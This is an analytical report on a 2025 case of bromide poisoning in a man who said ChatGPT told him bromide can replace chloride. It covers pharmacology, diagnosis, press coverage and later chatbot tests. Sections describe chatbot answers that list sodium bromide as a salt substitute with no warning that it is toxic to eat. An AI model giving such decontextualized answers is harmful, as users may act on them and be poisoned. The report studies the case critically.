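# Bromide poisoning after ChatGPT-linked advice to replace table salt: the 2025 case report

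## Bromide and how it poisons the body

In August 2025 three physicians at the University of Washington reported the case of a 60-year-old man who became psychotic after eating sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He told them he had read on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that bromide can replace chloride. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a reference range of 0.9 to 7.3, according to Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk's *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

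The man had bromism, an illness known long before ChatGPT. It is poisoning by bromide that has built up in the body, and it causes psychiatric, neurological and skin symptoms.

### A stand-in for chloride

Bromide is the ion of bromine, as chloride is of chlorine. Both ions carry a single negative charge, bromide is only somewhat larger, and both form sodium salts that dissolve easily in water. Outside the body, one can often replace the other. Manufacturers use sodium bromide in disinfectants, and bromide salts also go into photographic chemicals and oil-field fluids. A chemist who suggests bromide as a replacement for chloride may therefore be giving a good answer, provided the bromide is not meant to be eaten.

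Bromide is harmful in the diet because it resembles chloride. In *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, a scientific opinion for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025) conclude from studies in volunteers that the human gut absorbs about 96% of a swallowed dose, and that the ion then spreads through the water outside the cells. In rats, bromide displaces an equal number of chloride ions, so their combined concentration stays at about 110 millimoles per litre. If human blood behaves the same way, bromide had replaced nearly a fifth of the man's chloride when his level was 1,700 mg/L (21 millimoles per litre).

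GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, opens channels that let chloride flow into nerve cells, making the inside of each cell more negative and the cell less likely to fire. According to *Bromide*, a 2024 veterinary review of the drug, bromide passes through these channels more readily than chloride does and so strengthens the inhibition. Another review, *Established and emerging GABAA receptor pharmacotherapy for epilepsy*, places the main effect on the GABA receptor itself. The details remain unsettled, but either mechanism would explain why bromide calms people and suppresses seizures.

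It is less clear why bromide, a sedative, causes hallucinations. Biyajima, Satoh and colleagues (2022), in *Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus mimicking Wernicke's encephalopathy*, list several kinds of damage that earlier researchers had reported: disturbed transport across cell membranes in the brain, changes in cerebral blood flow, and injury to the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, which help coordinate movement. None of these fully explains the psychosis, though the injury to Purkinje cells fits the unsteady gait of many patients.

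The symptoms of bromism are better established than its mechanism. Mild bromism causes tiredness, drowsiness and poor concentration. As the poisoning worsens, patients may become confused, irritable and forgetful, lose coordination, neglect themselves, hallucinate, or behave in ways that resemble schizophrenia. Acne-like eruptions often appear on the skin. A large enough dose can cause coma and death.

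A single mouthful causes few of these effects. In rats and mice, the dose that kills half the animals exceeds 3,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and in people an acute overdose mostly causes nausea and vomiting. Bromism develops over weeks, months or years of repeated intake, so someone who feels well the day after trying sodium bromide on food has learned almost nothing about whether it is safe.

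### Why bromide builds up

The body has no enzyme that breaks bromide down and excretes it slowly, mainly through the kidneys. In the volunteer study that Bennekou and colleagues rely on most, the half-life (the time the body takes to clear half of a substance) was 285.6 hours (about 12 days) after a swallowed dose and 225.6 hours (about 9 days) after an injected one. At a half-life of 12 days, a person loses less than 6% of the accumulated bromide each day. Someone who takes the same amount daily will accumulate it until the body holds about 17 days' worth.

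Bromide leaves the body slowly because of how the kidneys handle salt. They filter both chloride and bromide out of the blood, and then small tubes called tubules reabsorb most of both ions. The two ions compete to be reabsorbed, so more bromide passes into the urine when chloride is plentiful, and more returns to the blood when chloride is scarce.

Removing chloride from the diet slows the clearance of bromide. Bennekou and colleagues warn that a low-salt diet may significantly prolong bromide's half-life in people. In beagles, raising dietary chloride from 32 to 193 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day shortened the half-life from 69 days to 24. In rats, a salt-free diet cut the clearance of bromide to about an eighth of its usual rate.

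One veterinary case comes close to a natural experiment on how dietary chloride affects bromide levels. A Tibetan mastiff had taken potassium bromide for epilepsy for two years without trouble when its owner switched it to a food with 53% less chloride. Its bromide dose had not increased, but the dog began to stagger and fall, with 2,800 mg/L of bromide in its blood. It improved after its veterinarians lowered the dose by 15% and the level returned to about 1,500 mg/L, where it had been before the change of food.

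The 60-year-old man added bromide to his diet while removing chloride, the ion that would have helped him excrete it. The sodium in sodium bromide may have softened the effect. In another rat experiment, the half-life of bromide depended on how much sodium the animals ate, regardless of which negative ion came with it. If the same is true of people, his kidneys may have cleared bromide faster than they would have on a diet low in every kind of salt.

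Physicians treat bromide poisoning by stopping the intake and giving sodium chloride solution into a vein, often with drugs that increase urine flow, so that chloride displaces bromide in the kidney tubules. In patients with healthy kidneys, this can shorten the half-life from 10–12 days to about three, according to *Mind the Gap* (2015), a teaching case in the journal *Clinician Reviews*. A patient's bromide level would fall from 1,700 mg/L to 500 mg/L in about three weeks at a half-life of 12 days, but in five to six days at a half-life of three. For severe poisoning or failing kidneys, physicians can use haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

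The danger of a given bromide level is rather uncertain. Bennekou and colleagues collect differing thresholds from earlier authorities. One puts toxicity above 500 mg/L, another associates bromism with 959 mg/L, and several regard levels over 2,000 mg/L as severe or possibly fatal. There are also reports of bromism at 40 mg/L. Age, kidney function and length of exposure all alter the effect. On most of these scales, 1,700 mg/L is well into the toxic range and not far below a possibly fatal level.

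### An estimate of the daily dose

Eichenberger and colleagues do not say how much sodium bromide the man ate each day. This report's own rough estimate is based on the bromide level in his blood.

After several half-lives of steady intake, the amount of bromide that enters the body each day equals the amount that leaves. The total in the body is the blood level multiplied by the volume of distribution, meaning the volume of fluid that would hold all the bromide at the concentration found in the blood. Each day a fraction of that total, ln 2 divided by the half-life, goes out. So:

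daily bromide intake ≈ blood level × volume of distribution × ln 2 ÷ half-life

With a bromide level of 1,700 mg/L, a volume of 25 litres and a half-life of 12 days, his daily intake would have been 1,700 × 25 × 0.693 ÷ 12, or about 2,450 milligrams of bromide. Sodium bromide is 78% bromide by weight, so he would have eaten about 3.2 grams of it a day.

The constants agree with the EFSA opinion. Its two volunteer studies found volumes of distribution of 0.27 and 0.41 litres per kilogram, or 19 and 29 litres for an assumed body weight of 70 kilograms. Using these volumes would change the estimate to about 2.4 and 3.6 grams of sodium bromide. Three months is more than seven half-lives of 12 days, so the level would have come within 1% of its plateau.

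The half-life is the least certain input to the estimate because the man was avoiding chloride. If bromide left his body more slowly, a smaller daily dose would have been enough to reach the same level. With a half-life of 24 days, double the assumed value, he would have needed only about 1.7 grams of sodium bromide a day, after adjusting for his level not quite reaching its plateau in three months. With a half-life of 36 days, he would have needed about 1.3 grams. The 9-day half-life measured after injection would raise the estimate to about 4 grams.

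Dutch trials from the 1980s provide a check on the estimate of 2.5 grams of bromide a day. Healthy volunteers took sodium bromide capsules containing 4 or 9 milligrams of bromide per kilogram of body weight a day for about three months, as long as the man's experiment lasted. At the higher dose, the average bromide level reached 344 mg/L in men and 394 mg/L in women, and 638 mg/L in a later group of women. If the level rises in proportion to the dose, as it does in rats over a very wide range, then 1,700 mg/L in a 70-kilogram person corresponds to between 1.7 and 3.1 grams a day, a range that includes the estimate. However, the volunteers were eating chloride, so their results can't show how much the man's diet had slowed his clearance of bromide.

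The World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than 5 grams of salt a day, and average intake is about twice that. The estimated dose of some 3 grams of sodium bromide a day is therefore about a third of a typical day's salt, and a man who seasoned home-cooked food to taste could reach it without feeling that he was using too much. But it contains far more bromide than a normal diet. Bennekou and colleagues cite an average dietary intake in the Netherlands of 8.4 to 9.4 milligrams of bromide a day, so the estimate is more than 250 times the normal amount. It is also in the range of a medical dose, since physicians who prescribed bromide as a sedative usually gave up to 6 grams a day.

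### From sedative to online purchase

Bromide entered medicine in the mid-1850s, when the London physician Charles Locock gave potassium bromide to patients with epilepsy. He believed that masturbation caused convulsions and knew that bromides reduced sexual desire. His theory was false, but the convulsions lessened, and this success drew attention to the drug's calming effect, according to a history published by INHN, the International Network for the History of Neuropsychopharmacology. Manufacturers went on to sell bromide to the public in products such as Miles Nervine, a remedy for "nerves" introduced in 1884, and Bromo-Seltzer, a headache and hangover remedy introduced in 1888.

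Use of these products led to bromism. Eichenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that it contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), by the psychiatrist Packer in Psychiatric Times, gives a range of 1 to 10% and adds that well-documented figures are hard to find. The 8% figure is best treated as an upper estimate from a period of poor records, though even 1% would make bromism a familiar problem on a psychiatric ward.

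Bromide was still a problem in 1974, when *Bromide Abuse*, in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, described eight patients and called for stricter control. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to act the following year. Eichenberger and colleagues write that it eliminated bromide between 1975 and 1989, which matches the dates of its proceedings on two groups of non-prescription drugs. For daytime sedatives, the FDA's *Rulemaking History for OTC Daytime Sedative Drug Products* lists a first notice in December 1975 and a final rule in June 1979. For sleep aids, the process began on the same day and ended in February 1989, according to the FDA's *Rulemaking History for OTC Nighttime Sleep-Aid Drug Products*. Bromide had already been removed from Bromo-Seltzer in 1975.

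A potassium bromide tablet is still available in Germany for children with epilepsy, and veterinarians prescribe bromide to dogs. Most modern poisonings nonetheless surprise the doctors who find them. Some patients had taken large amounts of cough medicine containing dextromethorphan hydrobromide. Others had used dietary supplements bought online, swallowed Dead Sea salt meant for the bath, or, in one case, drunk two to four litres a day of a cola made with brominated vegetable oil. Packer also mentions an illegally imported teething remedy that poisoned an infant in New York. Sometimes nobody finds the source. Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar (2023), in *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap*, measured bromide levels of 1,100 and then 1,600 mg/L in a patient with no clear history of exposure.

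Recovery is common but not certain. *Intoxications related to bromide use* (Lelievre and Deguigne, 2025) reports good outcomes after rehydration in a series of French cases, many of them caused by medical treatment. Biyajima and colleagues treated two Japanese women who had taken non-prescription painkillers containing bromisoval, a sedative that releases bromide in the body. Both arrived with prolonged seizures and bromide levels of 868 and 959 mg/L, little more than half the American man's, and both had lasting memory problems after their levels fell. Bromisoval may itself be harmful before the body converts it, so the comparison with sodium bromide is imperfect. One of the women had not overdosed, and her physicians suspect that a few days of eating badly turned a chronic, unnoticed accumulation of bromide into acute poisoning.

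The US rule on daytime sedatives, *Drug products marketed as over-the-counter (OTC) daytime sedatives* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), applies to products that a seller labels or promotes as sedatives. Its wording does not cover sodium bromide sold as a chemical, which the 60-year-old man was able to order online.

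## The case report: the patient, the diagnosis and the link to ChatGPT

The man went to the emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric or medical history and said he took no medicines or supplements. His vital signs and neurological examination were normal, but blood tests showed high chloride, high bicarbonate and a phosphate level below 1 milligram per decilitre, where the normal range starts at 2.5. According to Eichenberger and colleagues, the hospital admitted him to monitor and correct these levels.

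On admission, the patient mentioned several dietary restrictions and said he distilled his own water at home. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him. Within 24 hours he had become more paranoid, was seeing and hearing things that weren't there, and had tried to escape. The physicians put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold for "grave disability", a legal ground for detaining someone too ill to meet basic needs. They gave him intravenous fluids and electrolytes, along with risperidone, an antipsychotic, which they raised to 3 milligrams a day. Once he was physically stable, they moved him to the psychiatric unit. He went home after three weeks, already off risperidone, and was still stable without it two weeks later.

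He told his physicians about the sodium bromide and ChatGPT only when his mind had begun to clear. The case report does not specify when he told them, but *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) places it after days of treatment. He also reported recently noticing acne on his face, small red growths on his skin, fatigue, insomnia, slight unsteadiness and excessive thirst.

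His physicians thought bromism the most likely diagnosis before they learned of his exposure. According to the case report, they already had the blood results and had consulted poison-control specialists, so the diagnosis did not depend on what he told them about salt. Packer, in Psychiatric Times, reverses this order, writing that the laboratory results did not signal bromism until the man's exposure became known.

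### A false chloride reading

The physicians' main clue was the anion gap, which is measured sodium minus measured chloride and bicarbonate. Blood as a whole is electrically neutral, but these three tests leave out some ions, chiefly negatively charged proteins, so the result is normally a small positive number. Laakman, Fleishhacker and Krasowski (2022), in *Data on the clinical, analytical, and laboratory factors*, give a reference range of about 8 to 16. The man's results, in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), were:

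141 − 126 − 36 = −21

At least one of his sodium, chloride and bicarbonate readings was almost certainly wrong. According to those readings, his chloride and bicarbonate carried more negative charge than his sodium could balance, and the other positive ions in blood are too scarce to make up a difference of 21.

Negative anion gaps are very rare. Laakman and colleagues searched twelve years of results at the University of Iowa's hospitals and found 133 among 2.84 million serum and plasma samples. They attributed 63 to laboratory errors, contaminated samples or similar problems, and none to bromism. A doctor who sees a negative gap therefore has good statistical reason to suspect a laboratory error.

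The next most common explanation in Iowa, with 47 samples, was a long-standing build-up of carbon dioxide, which makes the kidneys retain bicarbonate to offset the acid. This could have misled the man's physicians, because his carbon dioxide and bicarbonate were both high, and they never found out why his carbon dioxide was raised. But the Iowa patients with this condition typically had high bicarbonate and nothing else out of range, whereas his chloride was also high, at 126 against an upper limit of 108.

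The patient had high chloride, high bicarbonate and normal sodium. A real excess of chloride would not have produced these results. When chloride rises, the body gives up bicarbonate to keep the charges balanced, as Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* explains, and the anion gap changes little. His physicians concluded that he had pseudohyperchloremia, a falsely high chloride reading caused by another substance that the test measures as chloride.

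Their laboratory measured chloride with an ion-selective electrode, as many hospitals do. The electrode has a membrane that interacts with chloride more readily than with most other ions in blood. This interaction creates a voltage, which the analyser converts into a concentration. Bromide is similar enough to chloride to affect the membrane too, and the analyser counts its contribution to the voltage as chloride. According to *Mind the Gap*, bromide interferes with all the common methods of measuring chloride, but it affects the electrode most.

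Bromide reacts more strongly than chloride with most of the materials used in these tests, as Rayamajhi and colleagues point out, so one bromide ion can count as several chloride ions. This raises the chloride reading even though bromide takes the place of chloride in the blood. If the electrode counted each bromide ion as one chloride ion, the total would look normal.

Aspirin-like drugs (salicylates) and very high blood fats can also cause a false chloride reading. The man's salicylate level and fasting blood fats were normal, so bromide was the most likely cause.

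This report's own rough estimate, based on his results, is that bromide added about 52 mmol/L to his chloride reading, or 2.5 mmol/L for each mmol/L of bromide. The estimate assumes that his true anion gap, with bromide counted alongside chloride, was about 10 mmol/L. Subtracting that gap and his bicarbonate (36) from his sodium (141) leaves 95 mmol/L for chloride and bromide together. Bromide made up 21 of that, leaving 74 for chloride, but the electrode gave 126. A true gap between 8 and 16 would put the error between 50 and 58 mmol/L.

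On this estimate, the patient's true chloride was far below the normal range, which starts at 98, although his test result was too high. That agrees with his physicians' view that chloride depletion helped raise his bicarbonate. The estimate assumes that the bromide sample dates from about the same time as the first chloride reading. If the laboratory took it later, after he had received fluids, his bromide was higher on arrival than the sample showed, and each unit of bromide caused a smaller error in the chloride reading.

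For comparison, Rayamajhi and colleagues described a patient in 2023 whose chloride was measured by two methods at the same time. The electrode gave 135 mmol/L, and a colorimetric test, which is less sensitive to bromide, gave 103. His bromide levels of 1,100 and 1,600 mg/L are equivalent to 14 and 20 mmol/L, so the difference of 32 means the electrode read 1.6 to 2.3 mmol/L higher than the colorimetric test for each mmol/L of bromide. The colorimetric test probably read slightly high too, so the true figure would be closer to 2.5.

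The size of the error varies, however. Earlier electrode readings in the same patient ran from 163 to more than 175. Chegondi and Totapally (2016), in *Spurious Hyperchloremia and Negative Anion Gap in a Child with Refractory Epilepsy*, report a reading of 171 in a girl whose bromide was only 691 mg/L, well under half the American man's. They also cite a rule that 5 units of bromide add 20 to the chloride reading. For the American man, the rule would give a true chloride of 42, which is hardly believable. A doctor can tell from a false chloride reading that something is interfering with the test, but not how much bromide the patient has.

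The man's physicians needed a separate test to measure his bromide level. They used inductively coupled plasma mass spectrometry, which breaks a sample into charged atoms in very hot gas and sorts them by mass. The method can tell bromine from chlorine because a bromine atom is more than twice as heavy. The result was 1,700 mg/L.

### The sentence about cleaning

Only one sentence in the case report describes what the man read on ChatGPT. Eichenberger and colleagues write that he replaced his salt after consulting ChatGPT, from which he had learned that "chloride can be swapped with bromide", and they add the qualification "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning".

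Readers have disagreed about who made this qualification. Firstpost's *AI errs* (2025) attributes it to the chatbot and says the man made the switch "even after reading" it. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* treats it as the physicians' note on where such a swap would make sense. Popular Science's *Man develops psychosis following ChatGPT’s salt-free diet* also attributes it to the physicians, as a theory that the program had not recognized the question as medical. It might even be the patient's own explanation, which he arrived at in hospital once he knew what bromide had done to him.

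A post on the internet forum LessWrong, *ChatGPT Caused Psychosis via Poisoning*, dismisses the qualification as "mere speculation". It argues that Wikipedia lists psychosis as a possible symptom of bromism, so ChatGPT would almost certainly have had that information. This doesn't show much, because a language model can have a medical fact in its training text and still leave it out of an answer about chemistry. The fact also doesn't show which uses of bromide ChatGPT's answer was about.

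The wording seems more like the physicians' than ChatGPT's. "Likely" suggests someone guessing at an answer they have not seen, and would be an odd word for a chatbot to use when listing a chemical's uses. Cleaning is also an "other" purpose only to someone who has eating in mind. ChatGPT could have produced the phrase if the man had mentioned his diet, but it would then have been close to a warning, and the physicians would presumably have said so.

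Later in the case report, though, they appear to assume that he did mention his diet. They argue that a medical expert would hardly have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a substitute for table salt. The comparison is fair only if he asked ChatGPT about food. If he asked a general chemistry question, the answer may have been sound, and the mistake was applying it to his diet.

How the sentence is read affects how much blame the chatbot deserves. If ChatGPT limited the swap to cleaning, the man ignored a limit that he had read. If the physicians added the remark, there is no evidence that he saw any limit, but also none that the answer concerned food. The sentence does not report that ChatGPT told him to eat sodium bromide on either reading.

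### Was it the bromide?

The evidence that bromide caused the psychosis is strong. The patient's bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the reference range, and his acne, unsteadiness and fatigue fit bromide poisoning. He was 60 and had never had a psychiatric illness. During his three weeks in hospital, his chloride reading and anion gap returned to normal and his psychosis improved.

Lelievre and Deguigne collected eight French cases of bromide poisoning from 2000 to 2022, with bromide levels from 90 to more than 2,120 mg/L. Six of the patients had falsely high chloride readings. Confusion and drowsiness were more typical of the group than hallucinations. All eight also recovered, without lasting effects.

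The man's recovery does not by itself show that bromide caused his hallucinations, because his physicians were treating several things at once. Risperidone would be expected to reduce hallucinations whatever their cause. Watanabe, Shiga and colleagues (2025), in *Severe Withdrawal Symptoms and Pseudohyperchloremia Induced by Bromvalerylurea*, describe a 19-year-old whose falsely high chloride reading fell as his hallucinations and agitation cleared. They attribute his symptoms to withdrawal from a sedative that releases bromide, not to the bromide itself, so improvement in both at the same time does not establish that bromide was the cause. The American man stayed well without risperidone, which supports the bromide explanation, but two weeks is a short time in which to rule out a relapse.

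His diet is the main alternative explanation for his symptoms. He described an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet, and tests showed that he was short of vitamin C, folate and vitamin B12. A lack of B12 can cause psychosis, and very low phosphate can cause confusion. His physicians attributed the low phosphate to refeeding syndrome, in which phosphate falls when a starved person starts eating again. But his phosphate was already low when he arrived, so for refeeding to be the cause, he would have had to start eating more before then.

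These deficiencies may have made him more vulnerable, but they can't explain the false chloride reading or the acne. The 82-year-old in the 2023 case had visual hallucinations with a normal B12 level, though he was seriously ill in other ways. Part of the diet's effect may also have come from slowing the removal of bromide from his body.

Packer raises a different possibility in Psychiatric Times, which is that the man may have had undiagnosed paranoid tendencies or orthorexia, an obsession with eating healthily. Packer thinks any psychiatrist would ask about these in a man who distils his own water for fear of contamination. However, the case report gives no reason for the distilling, so the fear of contamination is Packer's addition. Nor does it say when the habit began, so it could have been an early symptom of the poisoning. Packer also notes that people can develop bromism without any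 earlier psychiatric condition. Even if the man had always been somewhat suspicious, his bromide level of 1,700 mg/L is by far the best explanation for his hallucinations and attempted escape.

### How much ChatGPT contributed

There is far less evidence that ChatGPT led him to take the bromide. It consists of what he remembered, while recovering from psychosis, about a conversation at least three months old. Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to the chat log and write that they will never know for certain what he was told. They also could not establish which version of ChatGPT he had used.

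A log of the conversation would show whether the patient mentioned food, whether ChatGPT included a warning, and whether he asked anything further. Without a log, very different conversations fit his account equally well. He might have asked which ions can replace chloride and received a list, or asked what to put on his food and received a recommendation. Either could have left him remembering that bromide can replace chloride.

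His own account also limits what ChatGPT could have caused. After reading about the harms of table salt, he was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. Having studied nutrition in college, he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. According to the case report, he made this plan before he consulted ChatGPT. He then had to find a seller, order the chemical and eat it for three months.

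The patient could have avoided chloride safely by eating his food unsalted, but replacing salt with bromide made the experiment dangerous. He is unlikely to have found that idea in ordinary advice about salt. If his memory is right, ChatGPT probably gave him the idea of using bromide, though not the idea of avoiding chloride. It is impossible to say whether he would have found bromide anyway, through a search engine or a chemistry textbook. The word "influenced" in the case report's title is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

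Dolan (2025), in *His psychosis was a mystery*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, warns that a single case report cannot establish causation. The warning is too strong for the bromide, because the measured poison, the well-known illness it causes and the patient's recovery provide much of the evidence that a comparison group would. The link to ChatGPT is uncertain mainly because we don't know what the man read, and studying more patients would not reveal that.

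### Retellings in the press

Many journalists wrote as if they knew what was in the missing log. Gizmodo's *Man Follows Diet Advice From ChatGPT, Ends Up With Psychosis* says the man ate bromide "on ChatGPT's recommendation", apparently after being told that it could be "safely swapped" for chloride. The case report mentions no such recommendation and does not use the word "safely". The Gizmodo article later concedes that the answer probably had nothing to do with diet. The Daily Beast's *Man Develops Rare Medical Condition After Following ChatGPT’s Dietary Advice* cites the medical journal for the claim that ChatGPT "recommended" the replacement.

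In August 2025, Live Science wrote that the man "reported" what ChatGPT had said, and it mentioned the missing chat log. Its later article, *Diagnostic dilemma*, said outright that the chatbot "suggested" that he swap one salt for the other. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, an academic paper, also uses the stronger version, describing him as "following advice from the AI chatbot".

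404 Media's coverage was more careful. Its headline, *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, describes the man's own action, and the article quotes the disputed sentence in full, so readers could judge the qualification for themselves.

Packer complains in Psychiatric Times that newspapers sensationalised the case, but also repeats that "AI recommended" the bromide. Packer argues that the hallucinations of bromism are more relevant to psychiatrists than the chatbot, and recalls an older patient, a diabetic man who attacked an intern after mistaking a portable X-ray machine for the start of an alien invasion. His doctors suspected pneumonia, a urinary infection and low blood sugar, and had attributed his high chloride to laboratory error, a reasonable guess judging by the Iowa figures. The man was drinking six or seven bottles of Bromo-Seltzer a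 day, which came to light when Packer asked the man's wife about his constant belching and she took a blue bottle of it out of her purse.

Packer's preference is easy to defend on the evidence. Eichenberger and colleagues advise doctors to consider bromism when a patient has new psychiatric symptoms, high chloride and a negative anion gap, and that advice would be just as sound if the man had read about bromide in a library book. They also advise doctors to consider where their patients get health information. Asking this man about supplements had not uncovered the bromide, because he said he took none although he had been eating sodium bromide for three months.

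## Tests of what ChatGPT says about replacing chloride

Nobody can recover what ChatGPT told the man, but several people have since asked it similar questions. Their results are relevant to his case only if they used a model similar to the one he used, and OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT many times.

### Which version he used

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Eichenberger and colleagues infer from the timeline that the man consulted "ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0", but they do not give the date of his admission. "3.5" clearly refers to GPT-3.5, the model that free users of ChatGPT had until the summer of 2024. "4.0" is ambiguous because, as the LessWrong post *ChatGPT Caused Psychosis via Poisoning* points out, OpenAI never released a model under that name. The physicians may have meant GPT-4, which only paying users could choose, or GPT-4o, which free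 users could also use. The "o" is easy to mistake for a zero, but it is a letter, short for "omni" according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024).

The LessWrong post counts the timeline as evidence for GPT-4 and free access as evidence for GPT-4o, and gives the two models even odds. Free access is weak evidence for GPT-4o, because GPT-3.5 was also free and the case report does not mention whether the man had a subscription.

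OpenAI's release dates suggest that the man used a model older than GPT-4o, which the company introduced on May 13, 2024 (*Spring Update*, 2024). OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini on July 18, and gave Enterprise customers the new model a week later (*GPT‑4o mini*, 2024). The physicians tried GPT-3.5 themselves after hearing the man's story, so if they used the ordinary app, they must have done it by late July 2024. He had eaten sodium bromide for three months before he reached the hospital. In that case, he would have consulted ChatGPT by late April, before GPT-4o came out.

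This inference is wrong if the physicians used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's separate service for software developers, or wrote "3.5" loosely for whatever free version they had open. The case report's DOI, its permanent identifier, is weaker evidence. It contains the number 2024, although the journal published the article in August 2025. If the journal numbers manuscripts by year of submission, the physicians had written up the case by the end of 2024, but that date alone would not rule out GPT-4o.

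The LessWrong author cares which model the man used because people have linked GPT-4o to psychosis in its users more than any other model. That concern is about how long conversations with a chatbot affect users' beliefs, whereas the bromide in the man's blood would have been just as poisonous whichever model he had used.

### Asking again

Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and stated that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They do not publish their exact wording, the date or the full answer.

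The physicians' first-hand description of their question does not mention diet. Live Science's later article on the case instead describes the test as a set of questions about removing chloride from the diet. That version would reflect much worse on ChatGPT, because it would have offered bromide to someone who had just mentioned food.

A reporter at 404 Media ran a similar test on the morning of August 7, 2025, typing "what can chloride be replaced with?" ChatGPT answered that, if the question was about salts such as sodium chloride, other halide ions (the family that includes chloride, bromide and iodide) could often replace chloride, and it listed sodium bromide. It then asked whether the reporter had a specific context in mind. When the reporter added "in food", ChatGPT listed salty seasonings, including MSG and liquid aminos (a soy product), but it never warned against eating sodium bromide.

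The reporter also asked a question that made clear it was about sodium chloride. ChatGPT gave a qualified yes ("in some contexts"), and the reporter complained that the answer did not begin by saying that people eat sodium chloride.

The article does not name the model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 the same day but rolled it out gradually, so the reporter probably used an older model, most likely GPT-4o. If so, the test shows that ChatGPT was still mentioning bromide more than a year after the man's probable consultation. The test also weakens one of the physicians' complaints, because this time ChatGPT did ask about the purpose. But it asked only after listing sodium bromide, and someone who already had a purpose in mind could have stopped reading there.

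By October 2026 the models had changed again. For *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, an article for the newsletter Slow AI, Illingworth asked four chatbots what he calls the man's question, along with five common health questions. None made the man's mistake. Illingworth found the answers good but incomplete, and he considers the omissions the problem now. His public summary does not name the chatbots or list the omissions.

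The summary also doesn't give the wording of Illingworth's question. He describes it as a question about how to replace salt, and the title mentions diet. If he asked about salt in food, he gave the chatbots context that the physicians' question lacked, and a modern chatbot should do well with it. His result is welcome, but nobody knows what the poisoned man typed, and the test doesn't show how a 2026 model would answer someone who asks only about chloride.

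### How much one answer can show

A language model generates text partly at random, so its answer to the same question can mention bromide on one try and not on the next. The physicians' single try, which did mention bromide, is compatible at the usual 95% level with a model that mentions it in any share of its answers above 5%.

Clean answers are just as hard to interpret in small numbers. The chance of four in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴, which does not fall to 5% until *p* reaches 53%:

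1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

If Illingworth asked each chatbot once, his result is compatible with a bromide answer about half the time. The calculation assumes independent tries at a single rate, but the four chatbots surely have different rates, so 53% is an upper limit on their average. For any one chatbot, a single answer without bromide excludes only rates above 95%. Excluding a rate above 5% would take 59 such answers in a row from the same model, and excluding a rate above 1% would take 299.

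The reported tries may also be unrepresentative. 404 Media's reporter got an answer mentioning bromide with one question, but a journalist who got a dull answer would probably not have written about it. Eichenberger and colleagues do not state how often they asked, and if they kept asking until bromide appeared, even the 5% bound would be invalid.

Repeated tests would not reproduce the man's conversation because, as the physicians note, ChatGPT's answers build on what the user has already typed. If he had spent an hour discussing table salt and blood pressure before asking about chloride, ChatGPT would have had context that a new conversation lacks. That context could have made it either more or less likely to mention bromide.

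The tests make the patient's story easier to believe. The one answer the physicians got from GPT-3.5 shows that ChatGPT could have told him something very like what he remembered. Without that evidence, a sceptic could have supposed that the patient, who was recovering from psychosis, had imagined ChatGPT's answer or misremembered a chemistry textbook. How often ChatGPT gave such answers is still unknown.

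### True, and still unsafe

Researchers who write about chatbot errors tend to classify the case as a "hallucination", a fluent statement that is false or made up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper on reducing medical hallucinations, cites it, for example. Going by the man's own account, the label doesn't fit, because replacing chloride with bromide is sound for some chemical purposes. A physician's column in The Mining Journal, *Urology pearls when AI advice turns toxic* (2025), likewise says the swap works for cleaning but not in the diet.

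*Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from December 1871, reports the view of Meredith Clymer, a New York doctor, that sodium bromide tastes very like common salt and can replace it on bread and butter, on eggs or in milk. Clymer was recommending a convenient way to take an epilepsy drug. His usual dose was 20 grains three times a day, or about 3.9 grams a day, slightly more than the roughly 3.2 grams that the 60-year-old man probably ate. There is no sign that ChatGPT drew on this note, but it shows that a statement about replacing table salt with sodium bromide can be accurate, even about food, and still be dangerous to a reader who takes it as dietary advice.

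Eichenberger and colleagues warn that AI systems can generate "scientific inaccuracies" and spread misinformation, but they identify nothing false in the answer they got in their own test. They also warn of "decontextualized information", meaning information without the context that would make it safe to use. This describes the problem better, provided that the man remembered ChatGPT's answer correctly. If ChatGPT instead told him that sodium bromide was safe to eat, it stated a falsehood, and "hallucination" would be the right word.

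Whether ChatGPT's answer is called a hallucination affects what counts as fixing it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5's answers, with web search on, were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. Someone checking for factual errors would pass the statement that bromide can replace chloride, so a model could stop hallucinating altogether and still give this answer.

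### Should ChatGPT have asked why?

The physicians mainly criticize ChatGPT for not asking why they wanted to know, as they presume a medical professional would have done. But their question, as they describe it, did not mention food. A doctor who is asked what can replace chloride can infer from the clinical setting that the question is probably about the body. A chemistry teacher who is asked the same question in class might reasonably answer "bromide" without asking why. The Mining Journal's columnist, who uses ChatGPT in his own practice, puts some of the burden on users, who must ask "in the right context".

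I think the objection is only partly successful, and for a reason that has nothing to do with medicine.

Chemists, students and dieters all use ChatGPT through the same text box, so the setting does not show why someone is asking. A short question about purpose would take the user a few seconds to answer, and in 404 Media's test the words "in food" were enough to change the answer from halides to seasonings. A warning that sodium bromide is poisonous if eaten regularly would have taken even less effort, since it applies whatever the purpose, but neither test produced one.

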